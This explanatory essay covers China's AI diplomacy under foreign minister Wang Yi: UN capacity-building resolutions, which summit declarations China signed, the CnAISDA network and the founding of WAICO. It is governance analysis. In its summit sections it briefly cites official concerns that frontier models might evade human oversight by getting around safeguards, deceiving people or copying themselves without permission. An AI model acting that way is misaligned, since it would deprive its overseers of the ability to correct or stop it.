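# How outside analysts read Wang Yi's AI diplomacy and China's stance on frontier AI safety

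## What Wang Yi has said about AI and how much weight analysts give it

Wang Yi is China's foreign minister and its most senior diplomat. Since 2024 he has told foreign audiences that AI must stay under human control, that all countries should have equal rights to develop it, and that the United Nations should lead its governance. Analysts inside and outside China disagree about whether these commitments are compatible, and about whether "human control", as Wang and other Chinese officials use the phrase, covers the dangers that researchers see in the most advanced systems.

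Wang is China's foreign minister, a member of the Politburo (the two dozen or so most senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party) and director of the office that serves the Party's Central Commission for Foreign Affairs, according to his official Ministry of Foreign Affairs profile, *Wang Yi*. Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, heads that commission. Party rank affects a minister's influence. When the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered who might succeed Wang, it judged that diplomats without a seat on the Party's Central Committee would have limited influence in the job. Wang was still foreign minister and a Politburo member on 3 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat holds talks with deputy PM of Luxembourg* (2026).

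Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One risk that researchers associate with it is loss of control (失控), in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Chinese policy documents more often use the word "controllable" (可控), which can mean human control of a system but also political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, warns in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that this double meaning blurs the line between extreme risks from AI and matters such as censorship of sensitive topics.

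Much of China's AI diplomacy is aimed at the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. China counts itself among them. Chinese diplomats offer these countries capacity-building, meaning help with the infrastructure, training, data and models they need to build and use AI. They also appeal to sovereignty, which in this debate means each state's right to develop AI and govern it by its own rules.

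### Xi's initiative and Wang's remarks of March 2024

Wang's statements draw on the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short document from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that Xi introduced that October. One of its eleven proposals calls for testing according to levels of risk, and for developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and keep it always under human control. Another says all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that hold others back. The document also calls on suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. The last proposal supports discussions at the UN about an international institution for AI.

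The demand for human control was fairly new among senior Chinese leaders. For years they had spoken of AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan concludes from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control of the technology. He traces the wording about human control to ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2021. Those norms were soft law from a single ministry, but Xi's later use of the phrase gave it the top leadership's endorsement.

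Wang discussed AI on 7 March 2024, at a press conference during the annual session of China's legislature. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised his answer in English in *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). He named three aims. AI should be a force for good, in line with ethics and international law. It should be safe, which for Wang meant constant human control, steadily better "interpretability and predictability", and plans to assess and control risks. And it should be fair, with an international institution under the UN and equal participation for all countries. He also urged people to embrace new opportunities but check the brakes before setting off.

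In the same answer he attacked the "small yard, high fence" approach, the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. Wang said such controls could not stop other countries' progress and would only break up supply chains and weaken humanity's ability to deal with risks. He therefore presented safety both as an aim in its own right and as a reason for Washington to lift its restrictions.

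Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, read the remarks favourably in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Its analysts noted that the list of three things to "ensure" was new, and they saw the inclusion of safety as the second item as "a strong signal" of government attention. They also welcomed Wang's support for a UN institution, which some experts think is necessary for reducing frontier risks. His attack on American policy worried them because tension between the two countries could slow or prevent cooperation that would benefit both.

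Wang's mention of interpretability is a real but limited signal. Interpretability (how far people can understand why a model produces what it does) is a research problem central to AI safety, and a foreign minister had no need to bring it up. Yet the official summary does not mention frontier models, any particular dangerous capability, or what should happen if a system escaped control. The same issue of AI Safety in China also includes contrary evidence. The government's main annual report to the legislature promoted applications of AI but did not mention large models or artificial general intelligence. A week before Wang spoke, a Chinese standards body had finished its security requirements for generative AI. Developers had to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% of the samples had to comply. The listed risks ranged from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination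 and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. Concordia AI's analysts judged that the standard mainly served social stability and content moderation, and they left open whether later versions would cover loss of control.

### The UN speech of September 2024 and the capacity-building plan

Wang had also promised in March that China would bring a resolution on capacity-building to the UN. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024, with American support. It was China's counterpart to a resolution that the United States had led through the Assembly that March. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reported that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called the American text "more general" and said the Chinese one focused on capacity-building.

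The UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), reflects that focus. Member states resolve to close the gaps in AI between and within countries, and they encourage richer states to provide training, technical assistance and technology on agreed terms. The resolution does not cover military AI. It refers to risk in general phrases, such as the "potential risks" of systems without adequate safeguards, and does not mention human control. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes the resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty. That is an interpretation, since the word "sovereignty" does not appear in the resolution. The text refers to national needs and priorities. It also contains repeated calls for states to respect human rights, which Wang did not mention when he presented China's plan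 for carrying out the resolution.

He did so on 25 September 2024 at UN headquarters in New York. China and Zambia hosted the meeting, and representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations came, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation* (2024). In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) asked for global governance that is balanced, open to all and multilateral. He also presented human control of AI, which in March he had set as an aim for everyone, as something China was already doing through AI that people can monitor and trace and through better laws.

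One sentence of Wang's speech is better known in a stronger form than he gave it. In the official English version, he warned that judgments "based solely on one's own values" would create division and hinder a common response to new challenges. The newsletter Geopolitechs wrote in the headline of *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* that he opposed a single set of values as the sole standard for AI governance. The official wording criticizes governments that judge others by their own values. The headline makes this a rule about what governance can be based on, which a reader could take as an objection to common standards in general. Wang did not go that far. In the same speech he offered to share China's methods of testing and certifying AI, and the plan he announced supports "global, interoperable" frameworks for assessing risk. His sentence is compatible with technical safety standards, provided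 states agree on them at the UN.

The plan has five goals and ten actions, which Geopolitechs reproduced in full. The goals are digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, literacy and training, data, and "AI safety, reliability and controllability". The first four actions cover infrastructure and joint laboratories, cooperation on models for fields such as health care and farming, AI for climate and biodiversity, and a platform for industry exchange and open-source communities. Three are about education and include a promise of ten workshops by the end of 2025, the only commitment in the list with a number and a date. Two deal with language resources and data. The tenth is an offer to exchange policies, to share practices in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation, and to jointly address ethical, safety and security risks.

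Safety is one of the five goals and one of the ten actions, and the action is weaker than the goal. Under the safety goal, the Chinese government proposed joint risk assessment of AI research and applications. The tenth action leaves out joint assessment and consists mostly of exchanging experience. In September 2024, China was therefore offering governments in regions such as Africa and South-East Asia training, infrastructure and models first, and advice on testing second.

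The count is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state cares about overall. Wang was speaking at a meeting on capacity-building and carrying out a resolution on the same subject. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* gives the meeting's purpose as understanding AI, bridging divides and sharing the benefits. A plan written for that occasion would emphasize training whatever its authors thought about loss of control. The same count gives a different result for Xi's 2023 initiative, a statement of general principles, in which four of the eleven proposals concern misuse, testing and human control, risk assessment, or technology for preventing AI risks. Counting items also gives a workshop the same weight as a global framework for risk assessment.

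In the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024), Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, called safety and governance "vital components" of capacity-building. He urged developed countries to share their experience of evaluation and regulation. This makes sense because a country that cannot test the systems it imports has little control over them. Zeng's view carries some weight because he has spoken publicly about frontier risks when few of his peers on official committees had. But he wrote as a supporter of the plan, which he described as a consensus between the government and China's AI community.

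Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language, was more suspicious. He argued that the plan extends older programmes for expanding Chinese influence, such as the Belt and Road Initiative, and that more influence over AI abroad would let Beijing shape how other countries develop it. Foreign users of Chinese models might then have to accept the Party's political red lines. His examples are Huawei's Arabic language model in Egypt and a joint venture of the Chinese company SenseTime in Saudi Arabia. Both predate Wang's speech, so they are evidence of commercial expansion that the plan might assist, not of the plan's effects.

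### Why analysts discount his words, and when they credit them

Few English-language analyses focus on Wang's statements about AI, and specialists usually rely on other evidence. Sheehan's 2024 survey of Chinese views on AI safety draws on scientists' papers, Xi's initiative and a major Party decision of July 2024, and does not mention Wang. Basu's critique of China's AI diplomacy is about the Chinese state and begins with Premier Li Qiang.

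One reason is that Wang adds little to what Xi has already said. Colville says the UN speech, like those of other Chinese representatives there, echoed Xi's directions, and a comparison of the texts supports this.

| Theme | Xi's initiative, October 2023 | Wang, March 2024 | Wang, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A duty of those who develop AI | An aim for all countries | A description of Chinese practice |
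| Technical qualities | Explainable, predictable, traceable | Interpretable, predictable | Open to monitoring, traceable |
| International body | Support for UN discussions on an institution | An institution under the UN | A "governance mechanism" within the UN framework |
| Foreign restrictions | Against exclusive groups and monopolies | Against "small yard, high fence" | Against walls, decoupling and hegemony |

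His ministry works the same way. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, put forward four propositions in August 2026 in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026). He supported each by quoting or paraphrasing a speech Xi had given the month before. To show that China takes safety seriously at home, he cited rules and frameworks that other parts of the government had produced.

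The foreign ministry does not regulate AI companies. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the American and Chinese leaders met in May 2026, describes the division of work among Chinese agencies roughly as follows.

| Body | Main role in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules; runs registration and pre-release testing of models |
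| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates policy across ministries; leads the programme to spread AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Supports regulation with technical work; oversees industry standards and testing bodies |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on long-term science policy; funds major projects |
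| Ministry of Public Security | Handles the law-enforcement side of regulation |
| Ministry of State Security | Takes part in tests for cyber vulnerabilities |
| Ministry of Commerce | Deals with export controls |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy |

Sheehan cautions that outsiders see little of the rivalries among these bodies, and that the government never made the NDRC's coordinating role public. The CAC's position is clearer. It gained that position during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that control of online content became the first priority of Chinese AI regulation in that period. In April 2023 the CAC drafted rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs. Chinese scholars objected in public,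 companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. In this account, regulators, academics and firms decided what Chinese developers must do, and diplomats had no visible part.

Wang's audience is another reason for analysts to be cautious. He speaks mostly to foreign governments, and he risks nothing with them by promising human control, because no one at a UN meeting can check how a laboratory in Hangzhou tests its models. More broadly, Sheehan sees the Chinese officials best placed to engage with Americans as often lacking power within the system, while powerful officials often don't have the experience or inclination to engage. Wang fits this pattern only in part, since his Politburo seat puts him well above an ordinary minister, but he does not run the CAC.

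Wang's speeches are repetitive because he keeps to the authorised line, which also makes them a useful record of it. If the leadership dropped human control from its position, the phrase would probably disappear from his remarks. He was still using it in October 2026, at a meeting reported in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

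Wang's statements on diplomatic matters have also been a fair guide to what followed. The resolution he announced in March 2024 passed in July. In September he proposed a "group of friends" for AI capacity-building at the UN, which by Basu's account now has eighty members, with China and Zambia as co-chairs. In June 2026 he said that China was speeding up preparations for a World AI Cooperation Organization (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*), and the organisation was founded in Shanghai the next month. The foreign ministry could do all of this itself, with other governments' consent, but keeping frontier models under human control depends on the CAC, the standards bodies and the companies.

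## What China signed and did not sign at the international AI summits

China signed the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Paris in 2025, and it endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026. It did not join either statement from the 2024 Seoul summit. It also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, a separate document from the 2025 Paris declaration. This record concerns the Chinese state more than Wang Yi, since Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation to Bletchley, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit.

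| Text | What signatories wrote about severe risk | Parties | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; problems of control | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 21 May 2024 | Safety as one of three linked goals | 10 countries and the EU | Did not sign |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | Did not sign |
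| Paris declaration, February 2025 | A general call for safe and trustworthy AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, by the lowest count | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | A general call for secure and robust AI | 86 countries and 2 organisations at first | Endorsed |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Misuse, misalignment and loss of control | 9 countries and several companies | Did not sign |

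### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government focused the Bletchley summit on frontier risk and decided that China had to attend. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the invitation caused considerable controversy. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), China and the other governments accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control.

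The commitments that followed were loose, with no thresholds or deadlines. Governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic safety policies, which could vary with national circumstances and laws. They also welcomed help for developing countries in building AI capacity, which China was already promoting. Beijing could accept the warning without changing anything it did. The warning is still the clearest statement about frontier risk in the summit texts that China has signed.

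A smaller group met on the second day to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement of the outcome, lists the EU, ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and ten countries, but not China.

China signed neither of the two statements issued at the Seoul summit. The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the first on 21 May 2024, and ministers from a much larger group issued the second the next day. Summaries of the summit often mention only one of the two, so their signatory counts differ. *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the leaders' figure of 11 signatories. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* gives the ministers' figure of 27 governments and the EU.

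The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) went further than the Bletchley Declaration. In it, ministers recognised that a model might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. They also acknowledged a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of models developed in their countries.

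China's absence from this list is not a public rejection. Brazil and Ireland, which had also joined the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from it too. The statement names only the governments that agreed to it, so it does not show whether a Chinese delegation attended. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, in which developers promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds. Singer and colleagues add that two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

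### The Paris declaration of 2025

China signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet on 11 February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Hallam (2025) reported for the German broadcaster DW, in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, that China's signature surprised some observers.

Published counts of the signatories differ partly because some include regional bodies and others do not. China Daily (2025), a state-owned newspaper, counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, or 60 parties. Reports of "around 60 countries", such as Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), blur that distinction. Timing is probably another reason, since governments can add their names to such declarations after a summit closes, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration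 almost a year later. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, including the Vatican. All of these counts include China.

The three governments gave quite different reasons:

- **China.** Zhang offered other governments cooperation on AI security and said China was ready to share its advances in the field, as RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported. He tied this to building "a community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase of Xi's diplomacy.
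- **United States.** Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that American AI would not become a tool for censorship. By CSIS's account, Washington also disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment.
- **United Kingdom.** A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security.

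Britain objected that the text was too weak, at least on security. Many safety advocates agreed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Caroli wrote for CSIS that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The word "safe" remained in a list of desirable qualities, but the concrete actions were a platform for public-interest AI, more work on AI's environmental impact and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

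Signing this text is therefore weak evidence about whether China worries about frontier risk. Beijing gave up nothing by signing, and the American refusal made its signature more valuable. China Daily's analysts argued within days that Washington's absence gave Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative greater relevance. That reading is partisan, but the contrast did help China present itself as the more cooperative power.

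### What China brought to Paris

Better evidence on frontier risk came from a side event, where a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They described it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies for reducing AI risks. The British and American institutes, announced at Bletchley, test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

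CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. In a June 2025 study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA would test models itself or take on other domestic duties. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The government thus avoided choosing among several groups competing for the role.

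Several people behind it have warned about catastrophic risk for years. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms that called for human control. Zeng Yi, who supported Wang's capacity-building plan, is also involved.

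The document they presented in Paris is stronger on frontier risk than the declaration China signed there. It proposes scientific consensus on red lines, and the English version also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version includes early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both versions make the UN the central platform and give safety institutes a role beside it. Singer and colleagues concluded from this that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN, the venue it usually prefers. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

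When the Carnegie study appeared, however, CnAISDA seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website existed only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Some member institutions do run safety tests, including whether a model will help users make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's exact relationship to the government is also uncertain. Singer and colleagues conclude that official backing probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions, but they consider the experts' own concern about safety genuine.

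Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a Tsinghua security centre, publicly championed the network. At a forum in Paris on 10 February, she said it had government support and was equivalent to other countries' institutes. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said China had chosen a network so that its many agencies, institutions and companies could all participate. She cited the Bletchley Declaration as part of the evidence that China took the risks of AI development seriously.

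She said most people see two levels of safety concern, how people apply AI and how the technology itself develops, and she added geopolitical interference as a third. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, in 2019 that China and the United States could keep AI under control if they worked together and with everyone else. If countries used advanced AI against each other, machines would be more likely to gain the upper hand. She blamed the hostile atmosphere on American efforts to block China's technological progress.

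Part of this argument is sound, because governments that distrust each other will find it harder to share test results or warn each other about accidents. But Fu blamed Washington almost entirely, much as Wang had when he attacked the "small yard, high fence" in 2024. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so her defence of open-source AI also suited them. She argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws, and that the opacity of some large companies' models is more worrying. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who shared the stage with her, agreed that openness makes problems easier to identify but warned that bad actors could misuse open models.

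### New Delhi and the Paris Call of 2026

The United States and the United Kingdom returned to the list of signatories in New Delhi. ThePrint (2026), an Indian news site, also names China, Russia and the EU as signatories. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported an original total of 86 countries and two international organisations, though some headlines said 88 countries. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia, gives a later total of 91 and lists respect for national sovereignty among the principles.

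Secure and trusted AI was one of seven themes in New Delhi, alongside others such as economic growth and wider access to AI resources. Signatories described security and robustness as the basis for trust and for greater social and economic benefits. Their commitments were vague and voluntary, such as pooling research capabilities. China's endorsement is therefore no better evidence of concern about frontier risk than its signature in Paris, and America's endorsement is similarly weak evidence.

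The Paris Call is much more specific. It came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. The signers agree to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models that should address loss of control, among other risks, according to the Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. Governments and companies also recognise the value of sharing information about serious "AI control incidents". The text has no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

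China is on neither list of countries endorsing the Paris call for AI safety and security. The first list included Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Dutch copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes a note that the text remains open to new endorsements, which explains the difference.

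China is also missing from the participants named in the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), which lists eight heads of state or government besides Macron, the US Treasury Secretary, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. China may have declined an invitation, or France may not have sent one. The United States attended and did not sign either. The Paris Call is not proof that Beijing refused to address loss of control.

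### How much a signature proves

One explanation of this record is that China joins when a text is broad and inclusive. Paris and New Delhi fit this explanation, since dozens of governments signed and development was a main theme. The Paris Call also fits, because a small group agreed there on detailed measures for frontier models. Bletchley fits less well because its main subject was frontier risk, though its participants included Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The Seoul ministerial statement is the hardest to explain. Many developing countries joined it, and the ministers devoted one of its three main parts to inclusivity and promised capacity-building, yet China is not listed. The explanation works for Seoul only if "broad" means loose commitments rather than wide membership.

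Another explanation is that China wants to take part wherever governments discuss rules for AI. Singer and colleagues come close to saying this when they call CnAISDA a "passport" to important conversations. China's presence at Bletchley, its vice premier's attendance in Paris and its endorsement in New Delhi all support the idea. Seoul and the Paris Call do not clearly contradict it, because a country can attend a meeting without signing, and a host can choose not to invite a country.

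The two explanations are compatible. China may want to attend as many meetings as it can but sign only what doesn't constrain its domestic policy. The Bletchley signatories left room for national differences, while the Seoul ministers agreed to work on thresholds and outside evaluation. This is the most plausible account of why China signed the first text and not the second, but it rests on very few cases, and Chinese officials may have had other reasons for not signing at Seoul.

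Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration and later joined the Paris Call, which shows that a government can care about frontier risk and still reject a weak text. China's signature at Bletchley means more than its signature in Paris because the governments at Bletchley named catastrophic harm and problems of control, though signing did not oblige China to test any models.

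An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a domestic version of the companies' Seoul pledge, with some of the same commitments. Seventeen Chinese firms signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues regard this as a victory for China's safety advocates. But they found that, as of June 2025, China's international engagement had not yet produced substantial domestic policy on AI safety, particularly on rigorous evaluation of its own frontier models.

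## Whether the focus on development and sovereignty leaves room for frontier risk

Premier Li Qiang proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Wang Yi promoted it at a press conference on 17 June 2026, where he said every country was welcome to take part. Because WAICO was China's project from the start, its founding terms are better evidence of Chinese priorities than the declarations other governments drafted for the AI summits they hosted.

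Wang was speaking at the launch of a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, in which the State Council Information Office criticised trade wars and stressed support for developing economies. At the same time, France was hosting a summit of the G7 group of rich democracies, without China. Quartz, an American business news site, reported that the G7 governments were debating whether to limit access to American AI systems to trusted allies. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the NDRC, told the Beijing press conference that China rejected closed and exclusive models of development, as Zhao reported. Wang could therefore invite every country to join on the same day that the G7 was discussing restrictions on access.

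Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July, alongside representatives of 28 other countries. The founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). No major Western democracy signed, according to a set of essays for the Asia Society, an American institution (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*), bringing the total to at least 34.

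### What members agree to

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article. The agreement's main terms are as follows.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purposes | AI that is available to all; an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it; a narrower AI divide; joint work on risks and on safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI |
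| Functions | Matching supply and demand among members; capacity-building; coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards; joint research and an open-source ecosystem; support for the UN process |
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Membership | Open to all states, with the council's approval |
| Decisions | Consensus, or two-thirds of members present and voting if consensus fails |
| Money | Members' annual contributions, project revenue, and gifts that the council approves |
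| Start and exit | In force after three ratifications; members can leave with a year's notice |

None of these terms creates a duty concerning frontier models. According to Magliveras, members do not promise to test powerful systems, report accidents or admit inspectors, and their clearest obligation is to pay an annual contribution. One of the four purposes mentions risk, in wording general enough to cover anything from biased hiring software to loss of control.

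The agreement would still allow a safety programme later. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, and the voting rules would make that fairly easy. With 29 members, 20 would form a quorum and 14 votes could pass a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds of 20.) He is more worried that WAICO could start work with only three members and never gain many more.

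Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. He pledged that over five years China would provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, set up AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and install its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries (Caixin Global, 2026). He also promised better laws and standards to keep AI safe and controllable, but all the pledges with numbers were development aid.

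### Competition for attention and money

These pledges support the most common worry about WAICO, that capacity-building will crowd out work on severe risks because diplomats' time and a new organisation's budget are limited. Xiao (2026) comes close to conceding the point in *China's vision for global AI governance*, written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in support of Beijing's approach. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, argues that effective governance needs innovation, security and development together, but she also says that for many countries in the Global South, uses in health care or farming are often "more immediate" than debates about frontier models.

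She is probably right about what those governments want. All UN members met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew more than 1,500 submissions from governments and other groups. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society's account of WAICO, reports that most non-government groups ranked safety first while governments gave priority to capacity-building. The governments' ranking did not originate with Beijing, but an organisation of governments will probably follow it and give frontier risk less attention unless some members push for more.

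Defenders of the Chinese approach reply that countries cannot manage risk without the technical capacity to test imported systems and judge a developer's report of an accident. This is a good argument for teaching officials how to evaluate AI systems, but a weaker one for WAICO as it stands, because 5,000 training places over five years is about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and courses on how to use Chinese products would do little for safety.

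Safety work inside China is also evidence against a simple trade-off between development and frontier safety. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society essays, found at the Shanghai conference that a growing network of Chinese institutions was working on frontier safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built large systems for evaluating models, and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic risks. This work expanded in the same year China was preparing WAICO. Triolo saw little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to demand access to other developers' models before release. This is the main weakness of the safety work, and it has little to do with foreign aid.

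Several Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying so, since they also want the chips for training. But the claim is plausible, because a company short of computing power has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one.

### Whether frontier rules need most of the world

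Supporters of China's position also argue that rules made by a few rich countries would lack legitimacy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The fullest version of the argument is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report, whose contributors ranged from staff at Alibaba Cloud and Tencent to academics in Britain, Germany and Brazil. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that data, algorithms and foundation models (large models that developers adapt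 for many purposes) cross borders, so no country can escape the risks or contain them through its own regulation. They want a framework centred on the UN to cover both major risks and inclusiveness, and the report has a chapter on each.

The contributors were international, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference itself. Their evidence is also stronger for the claim that AI causes problems than for the claim that frontier AI needs global rules. They cite a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% of these concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Better reporting may explain part of the increase.

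The argument from reach is weak when applied to the training of frontier models. The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Quartz. A rule about how companies train and test their strongest models would achieve most of its purpose if only those two countries followed it. WAICO does not include the United States, so its rules would not reach many of the most important companies.

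The argument is stronger when applied to how people use models after release. People can misuse a downloaded model in any country, and the police or regulators there may be the only ones able to stop them. Governments also have more reason to enforce rules they helped to write.

### Sovereignty and outside inspection

More money would not settle a disagreement about who may inspect whom. In July 2026 the CAC published an initiative on governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), which included a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Johanna Costigan highlighted the phrase in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Shanghai conference. The phrase expresses the respect for national differences found throughout Chinese AI diplomacy, though it does not come from the WAICO agreement.

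Governments can share technical standards while respecting each other's different systems, but outside inspection is much harder to reconcile with that respect. To confirm that a company has kept a dangerous model under control, foreign inspectors might need its test results, its accident records or access to the model itself. A government that claims the right to regulate AI in its own way can cite that right as a reason to refuse them. China is not alone in this, since American officials would also be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI.

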